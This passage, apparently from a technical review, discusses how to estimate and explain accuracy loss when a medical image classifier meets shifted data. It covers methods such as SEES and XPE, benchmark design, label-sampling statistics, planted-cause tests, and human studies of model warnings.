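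The SEES method explains a mismatch and estimates how much accuracy will change as a result. It assumes that the labels and a few features have changed together, and that the other features keep their distribution for any given combination of label and changed features. It searches for the features and weights that make the source data match the target inputs, then uses the weights to estimate the change in accuracy. In the COVID example, which was constructed to satisfy this assumption, SEES correctly selected age and estimated a loss of 16.7 points, where the true loss was 15.5. A method that assumed label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumed covariate shift estimated 1.6. On real shifts between states and years, the typical error of SEES was 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the other two methods.

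Decker and colleagues take a different approach, called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE). It matches each target film with a similar source film and uses that film's label. It then undoes the differences between the two films in various combinations and measures the model's loss for each. Suppose a film from B has white specks over the lungs and darker edges than its match from A. The loss is 0.1 with neither change, 0.2 with only the dark edges, 1.5 with only the specks and 1.6 with both. The Shapley values, which divide the total increase of 1.5 between the two changes, are 1.4 for the specks and 0.1 for the edges, so staff should clean the detector and can ignore the edges.

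On chest X-rays with artificial damage, XPE's attributions had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.79 with the true changes in loss, depending on the damage. Two methods based on changed or important features never exceeded 0.10. XPE matches new films to source films and borrows their labels. These labels are right if each film keeps its label when it changes. But the matching uses all source films equally, so it would label only about 1.2% of hospital B's films as pneumonia, although 34.2% show it. About a third of the films would get the wrong label, and XPE would count many of the model's correct answers as errors.

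Causal diagrams offer a third way to connect changes in the data with loss. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among the parts of such a diagram and attributes none of it to parts that changed without affecting performance. Decker and colleagues object that such methods require complete knowledge of how the data arise, which is rarely available.

With labels, a hospital can check whether a described difference matters. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to match it, on which accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower. The top description was "photos taken from Instagram", and they conjecture that such photographs contributed to the drop. They also used VisDiff to compare the images that two networks classified correctly with those they misclassified, which more often showed people interacting with objects.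 Accuracy on ImageNet images with and without people differed by 2.7 points for one network and 3.6 for the other. If the gap is similar in ImageNetV2, more people in the photographs can account for only a small part of the drop.

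## How could an interpretable warning be validated?

The fuller of the two warnings for hospital B predicted an accuracy of 82% instead of 90% and attributed the loss to a larger share of portable-scanner films. It could be wrong about the loss, or right about the loss but wrong about its cause. Even if it is right about both, staff may ignore it or respond badly. Each possibility needs its own test. Labelled datasets can show whether accuracy falls when a method predicts that it will. Deliberately created shifts can show whether the stated cause is the real one. Only studies of the people who receive the warning can show whether it improves their decisions.

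### Keeping whole families of shift out

Suppose a researcher blurs a labelled set of films at 1,000 evenly spaced strengths and trains a meta-predictor on a random 800 of the resulting datasets. About 96% of the other 200 will have at least one neighbouring strength in the training set. The meta-predictor only has to interpolate between nearly identical datasets, so its error on those 200 will be low, but that error doesn't measure how well it would work on films from a new scanner.

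A sound benchmark removes every blurred dataset from the meta-set before testing on blur, then does the same for noise, contrast, patient age and each other family of change. At least one held-out family should consist of real transfers between hospitals, because Guillory and colleagues' fitted lines worked on new kinds of synthetic change but much less well on natural photographs. The families should also differ in origin, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of ALSA, which covered synthetic corruptions, newly collected photographs, changed mixes of groups, different image sources and changes over time.

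All altered versions of the same films should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Where dates matter, the training data should also be older than the test data. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites work by Pendlebury and colleagues showing that ignoring time order when splitting data inflates reported performance.

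*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found a similar effect in the related problem of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few of its questions. Some methods use past models' results to learn which questions to choose. In all five comparisons on models that were newer, from other families or in a different score range, these methods did worse than choosing questions at random.

The benchmark also needs harmless shifts, such as those in the hospital records used to test D3M for false alarms. Without them, a test that reacts to every change would look perfect.

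### Worst cases and labels saved

An average can hide the error that matters most. If one method is off by 4 points on each of 20 datasets, and another is off by 2 points on 19 of them and by 30 on the last, the second has the lower average error, at 3.4 points, but a hospital would probably prefer the first. *ODD* (2025), which builds on Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, therefore reports, as they do, how often estimates are too high and by how much. A benchmark should also report the largest error in each held-out family.

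The number of families limits what the benchmark can establish. If a method makes no large error in any of ten independent families, then at 95% confidence it could still fail in up to 26% of such families. Adding more datasets to the same ten families would not lower that figure.

The benchmark should also convert each error into the number of labels that would give equal accuracy, the yardstick that Fu and colleagues used. If a model's accuracy is p, a random sample of n labels gives an estimate that is off by e on average, where

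n ≈ 0.64 · p(1 − p) / e².

For a model that is right 80% of the time, a label-free accuracy estimate that is off by 4 points on average is about as accurate as an estimate from 64 labeled examples. An average error of 2 points is equivalent to using about 255 labeled examples, and an error of 8 points to using about 16.

### How often a warning would be right

Staff who receive a warning want to know how likely it is to be right, and this depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose a hospital group checks 1,000 batches of films and the model fails on 5% of them. A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate then gives these results:

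| Batches | Number | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87.5 |

Only 40 of the 87.5 warnings, or about 46%, are right. That share would be 14% if 1% of batches were harmful and 80% if 20% were. The absence of a warning is more informative here, because it lowers the chance of failure from 5% to 1.1%.

The share of warnings that are right falls if the 5% false alarm rate holds only for batches with no shift, as with two-sample tests, because the test can also flag shifts that the model handles well. If a fifth of the harmless batches had such a shift, and the test detected 80% of those shifts, there would be 190 false alarms and 17% of the warnings would be right.

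In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms over 30 simulated days of monitoring census records with no shift. The population stability index, a common measure of feature drift, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Its usual alarm threshold does not change with batch size. KS tests raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days, and they detected a strong change in age on up to 90% of days. The MMD test also gave few false alarms, but it detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced.

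Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but increases missed changes. However, the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so they do not support the claim about false alarms. The daily batches also came from the reference data, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on harmless shifts.

### Checking a warning with labels

A hospital can check a warning by labelling a random sample of the batch. If 80 of the model's 100 answers are right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points, and the 95% interval is about 72% to 88%. That is enough to show that accuracy has fallen below 90%, but not to show whether an estimate of 82% or one of 76% is closer to the true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

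In the example with 1,000 batches, labelling 100 films after every warning would take 8,750 labels, compared with 100,000 for checking every batch. But this would not reveal the ten failures that raised no warning. To estimate how often the test misses a failure, the hospital would also have to check many batches without a warning, because only about 1 in 90 of those is harmful. A benchmark with known labels measures power with far less labelling.

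The warning can also help choose which films to label. Suppose a label-free score flags 20% of B's films as likely errors, and the model is right on 40% of the flagged films and 95% of the others. Its accuracy is then 84%. If the hospital labels 36 flagged films and 64 others, it will find about 75 right answers, which makes the model look 9 points worse than it is. The bias comes from labelling too many flagged films, and weighting each group by its true share removes it:

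0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 95% = 84%.

The interval is now about 5 points either way, compared with 7 for 100 films chosen at random. The hospital would need to label about 180 randomly chosen films to get an interval this narrow.

More generally, if films have different chances of selection, each label should have a weight of one divided by its film's chance. This works only if every film has some chance of selection. A hospital that labels only the films on which the model is least confident cannot correct the result by weighting, because it learns nothing about the errors the model makes with high confidence.

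### Planting a cause

Labels can show that accuracy fell, but the cause remains uncertain unless a researcher controls it. A planted-cause test works as follows:

1. Copy a labelled set of source films and make one harmful change, such as blurring them. Check with the labels that accuracy falls.
2. Make a second change that leaves accuracy alone, such as printing a hospital's name in the corner.
3. Give the altered films to the warning method without labels and record which cause it names.
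4. Undo each change separately and measure accuracy again.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and removing the blur restores it to 90% while removing the printed name leaves it at 82%, the method should identify the blur as the cause. A method that identified the printed name would have found a real change in the data, but not the one that lowered accuracy. Repeating the test with only the printed name added shows how often the method reports a cause when there is no failure.

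Causes can also interact, so the researcher should test each one by adding it alone as well as by removing it. In the earlier example, suppose B has both more portable-scanner films than A and older scanners, which together lower accuracy by 14 points. Restoring A's mix of films would raise accuracy from 76.4% to 89.4%, which suggests that the mix caused 13 points of the loss. But giving A the mix from B would lower its accuracy by only 8 points. The older scanners reduce accuracy more when more of the films come from them, so a warning that named only the mix would pass the removal test but miss part of the cause.

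At a real hospital, nobody can undo a change exactly. Sharpening blurred films, for example, may introduce other distortions. Applying the same processing to A's films would show whether the processing itself alters accuracy.

Some explanation methods have passed tests of this kind on single images. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, trained models on data with a planted spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that has nothing to do with the task. From one misclassified image, their method identified that correlation as the cause of the mistake. The method explains mistakes using concepts people understand, but it takes a label to know that the image was misclassified in the first place. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) added or removed patterns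 in images by hand and checked that the model's prediction changed.

### Documented differences in MetaShift

Artificial blur is easy to control but may not resemble the differences between real datasets. As a compromise, *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts ordinary photographs into 12,868 sets across 410 classes. Each set has a documented context, such as cats with a sink or cats with a fence, based on tags that people had already given to the objects in each photograph.

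Many photographs of cats with a sink also show a tap, so Liang and Zou measure how much two sets X and Y overlap:

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

If 40 photographs show a sink, 25 show a tap and 20 show both, the overlap is 20/25 = 0.8. Within each class, these overlaps link the sets of photographs in a network, and Liang and Zou calculate the distance between two sets from their positions in it.

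They then trained classifiers on sets at various distances from the test photographs. In the cat-versus-dog task, the test photographs always showed dogs with shelves, and the cats in the training data were always on sofas or beds. Only the contexts of the training dogs changed. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network at the smallest and largest distance in each task.

| Task | Smallest distance | Accuracy | Largest distance | Accuracy |
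|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 0.44 | 84% | 1.43 | 24% |
| Bus or truck | 0.81 | 95% | 1.52 | 61% |
| Elephant or horse | 0.44 | 96% | 1.44 | 73% |
| Bowl or cup | 0.16 | 89% | 1.31 | 28% |

The test photographs stayed the same, so harder photographs cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Changing the training contexts back restores the accuracy, so this is also a removal test. At a distance of about 1.4, accuracy was still 73% for elephants and horses but only 24% for cats and dogs.

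Researchers could give a warning method the training and test photographs and score whether it identifies the documented context. The scoring would need to accept related contexts as well as exact matches, because contexts occur together. If a warning identifies "indoor furniture" where the tag is "shelf", it may describe the real cause better than the tag does.

### Can people name a planted shift?

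Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, tested whether people using software can find a planted difference between old and new photographs of faces. In one task, the new photographs included more people with glasses, smiles and neckties, and in the other, more people with hats and facial hair. Sixty participants compared the old and new photographs side by side. Each participant used one of two similarity measures and both of two browsing methods, and fifteen people tried each combination on each task.

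| Planted change | Found with the best combination overall (of 15) | Found with any combination (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Hats | 15 | 58 |
| Smiles | 13 | 33 |
| Glasses | 7 | 26 |
| Facial hair | 6 | 15 |
| Neckties | 4 | 9 |

The best combination started from a single unusual photograph and showed its nearest neighbours in both datasets, which it found using a network trained to distinguish the two. Even so, its users averaged 0.5 to 1 wrong answers each, depending on the task, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 for the other combinations. The study did not measure a classifier's errors, so it tested whether people can name a shift, not whether they can tell which shift causes errors.

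### Explanations and hidden shortcuts

A planted shortcut is a stricter test, because the model itself then depends on the cause. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could recognize the class by this mark alone.

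To check whether a network had learned to rely on the planted mark, they added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the mark if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class. They used networks with less than 10% switching as controls.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The similarity score is 1 for identical images, and 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods.

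| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it to a large extent when the network ignored it. For dogs, the heatmaps in the two cases looked almost the same. A blurred background was harder to detect than a tag or stripes. When the images contained no mark, as they would if the user did not know to look for one, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong.

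In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The table gives their median ratings for networks that relied on a planted mark.

| Explanation | Not told about possible marks | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
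| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but no type of explanation led people who had not been warned about marks to clearly reject the faulty networks. Among people who had been warned, only those using concept scores clearly rejected them. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, so the user has to suspect the right concept first. Adebayo and colleagues note that their 2020 study found that some explanations could reveal a shortcut, but users in that study already knew what the shortcut was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may work even for unknown shortcuts.

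Heatmaps may not warn hospital B if the model learned to rely on A's tag and B's films have none, because the explanations failed in that same situation. Comparing A's films with B's could reveal the missing tag, but staff would still have to test whether its absence affects the model's predictions.

### What people do with warnings

Interpretable warnings are only worth the effort if they lead to better decisions, and almost all the evidence on this comes from warnings about single inputs. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to the hospital example. In it, 33 radiologists saw chest X-rays with a model's suggestion, and in half of the cases an alert marked unusually high or low confidence. The alerts made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong.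 But the radiologists had already answered seven of the eight relevant cases correctly on average before they saw the suggestion, so there was little room for improvement.

In a preliminary study with four radiologists and four other physicians, Radensky and colleagues also tried an alert for unusual input, such as a child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults. All four other physicians wanted this alert, but only one radiologist did. One participant called it "more of a nuisance than anything".

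*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, describes an online experiment in which warnings had a clearer benefit. Participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions. They tended to make similar adjustments for familiar and unusual cases, although unusual ones needed larger corrections. A warning on unusual cases brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction. Adding a message that endorsed the algorithm on familiar cases raised the improvement to 49%.

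Such endorsements can also cause overreliance, where people accept wrong answers because they trust the system. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Awadalla and colleagues showed 192 members of the public made-up test results from health apps. Some results came with a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the input resembled the training data. The score changed how much people trusted the results and, to a smaller extent, how willing they were to act on them. The study did not measure whether their decisions were right.

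In the same paper, a skin-lesion model's accuracy fell from 92% on its own data to 74% on another collection, but the Mahalanobis detector recognized only 10% of the new images as unfamiliar. The score was designed to give familiar images at least 90 out of 100, so about nine in ten of the new images would have scored that high too. Those scores would have led users to trust the model more on data where it was wrong about a quarter of the time. People may be inclined to trust a model more on unfamiliar data even without a score. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports Chiang and Yin's finding that people relied on a model more on such data, although it performed worse there.

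In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of risk for a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. Five other networks judged the same 2,919 scans, and disagreement with the detector served as a warning. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five networks agreed with it on 138 of them, so a radiologist who took full agreement as reassurance would have been misled on nearly a quarter of the detector's errors.

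The value of the warnings also depended on how common bleeding was. For scans in which the detector found no bleeding, the possible gain in accuracy exceeded the rate of false alarms if 30% of patients had a bleed (3.4% against 1.1%), but not if 5% did (0.4% against 1.4%). Fang and colleagues calculated these gains by assuming, without testing it, that radiologists would correct the errors in flagged scans.

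### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms stop responding to alarms. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers most often complained about alerts that went off while the model was working well. Some teams had silenced them, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, adds that experienced engineers preferred to filter alerts themselves, because even a false alarm can be informative to someone who knows the system.

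One company was building a second model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers had rarely acted on. This would reduce noise, but if engineers had wrongly learned to ignore a certain alert, the filter would make that mistake permanent. The November 2026 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* still lists alert fatigue and threshold choice among the open problems.

A warning that names a cause might help, because staff could quickly dismiss it if the cause is harmless. It might also make a false alarm more convincing. None of these studies compared warnings that name a cause with warnings that don't.

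### A trial of dataset-level warnings

No published trial seems to have tested whether a warning about a whole dataset, with or without a stated cause, improves people's decisions. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) comes closest. It asked users to rate a monitoring system's alarm reports, and the ratings were clearly favourable for one dataset but not for the other. These ratings do not show what the users would have done. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) leaves for future work the question of whether its warnings help engineers.

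A first trial could use simulated batches with known accuracy. It would randomly assign the staff responsible for a model to receive no warnings, bare alarms, or alarms with an expected loss and a cause. Both kinds of alarm would go off on the same batches, so only their content would differ. For each batch, staff would choose whether to continue, label a sample, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats a similar set of responses as a single decision problem, and notes that earlier work had not evaluated such policies under controlled conditions.

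| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Failures caught | Share of harmful batches on which staff stop or repair the model |
| Needless interruptions | Share of harmless batches on which they do so |
| Right remedy | Share of repairs that restore accuracy |
| Effort | Labels and working hours per batch |
| Overreliance | Failures missed when there is no warning, and wrong remedies when the stated cause is wrong |

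To measure overreliance, the trial has to include failures that trigger no warning and some warnings that name the wrong cause. Staff who have gone months without an alarm may check less than staff who never had a monitoring system, and this can be detected only by comparing them with the group that gets no warnings. The trial should also run long enough for alarm fatigue to develop, with harmful batches about as rare as in practice.

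A trial in real hospitals would have to be large. Suppose staff catch 50% of failures with a bare alarm and 80% with a full warning. The trial would need about 36 harmful batches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If 5% of batches are harmful, that means 1,440 batches in total, or a year of weekly batches from 28 hospitals. Batches from the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so the number required would be higher.
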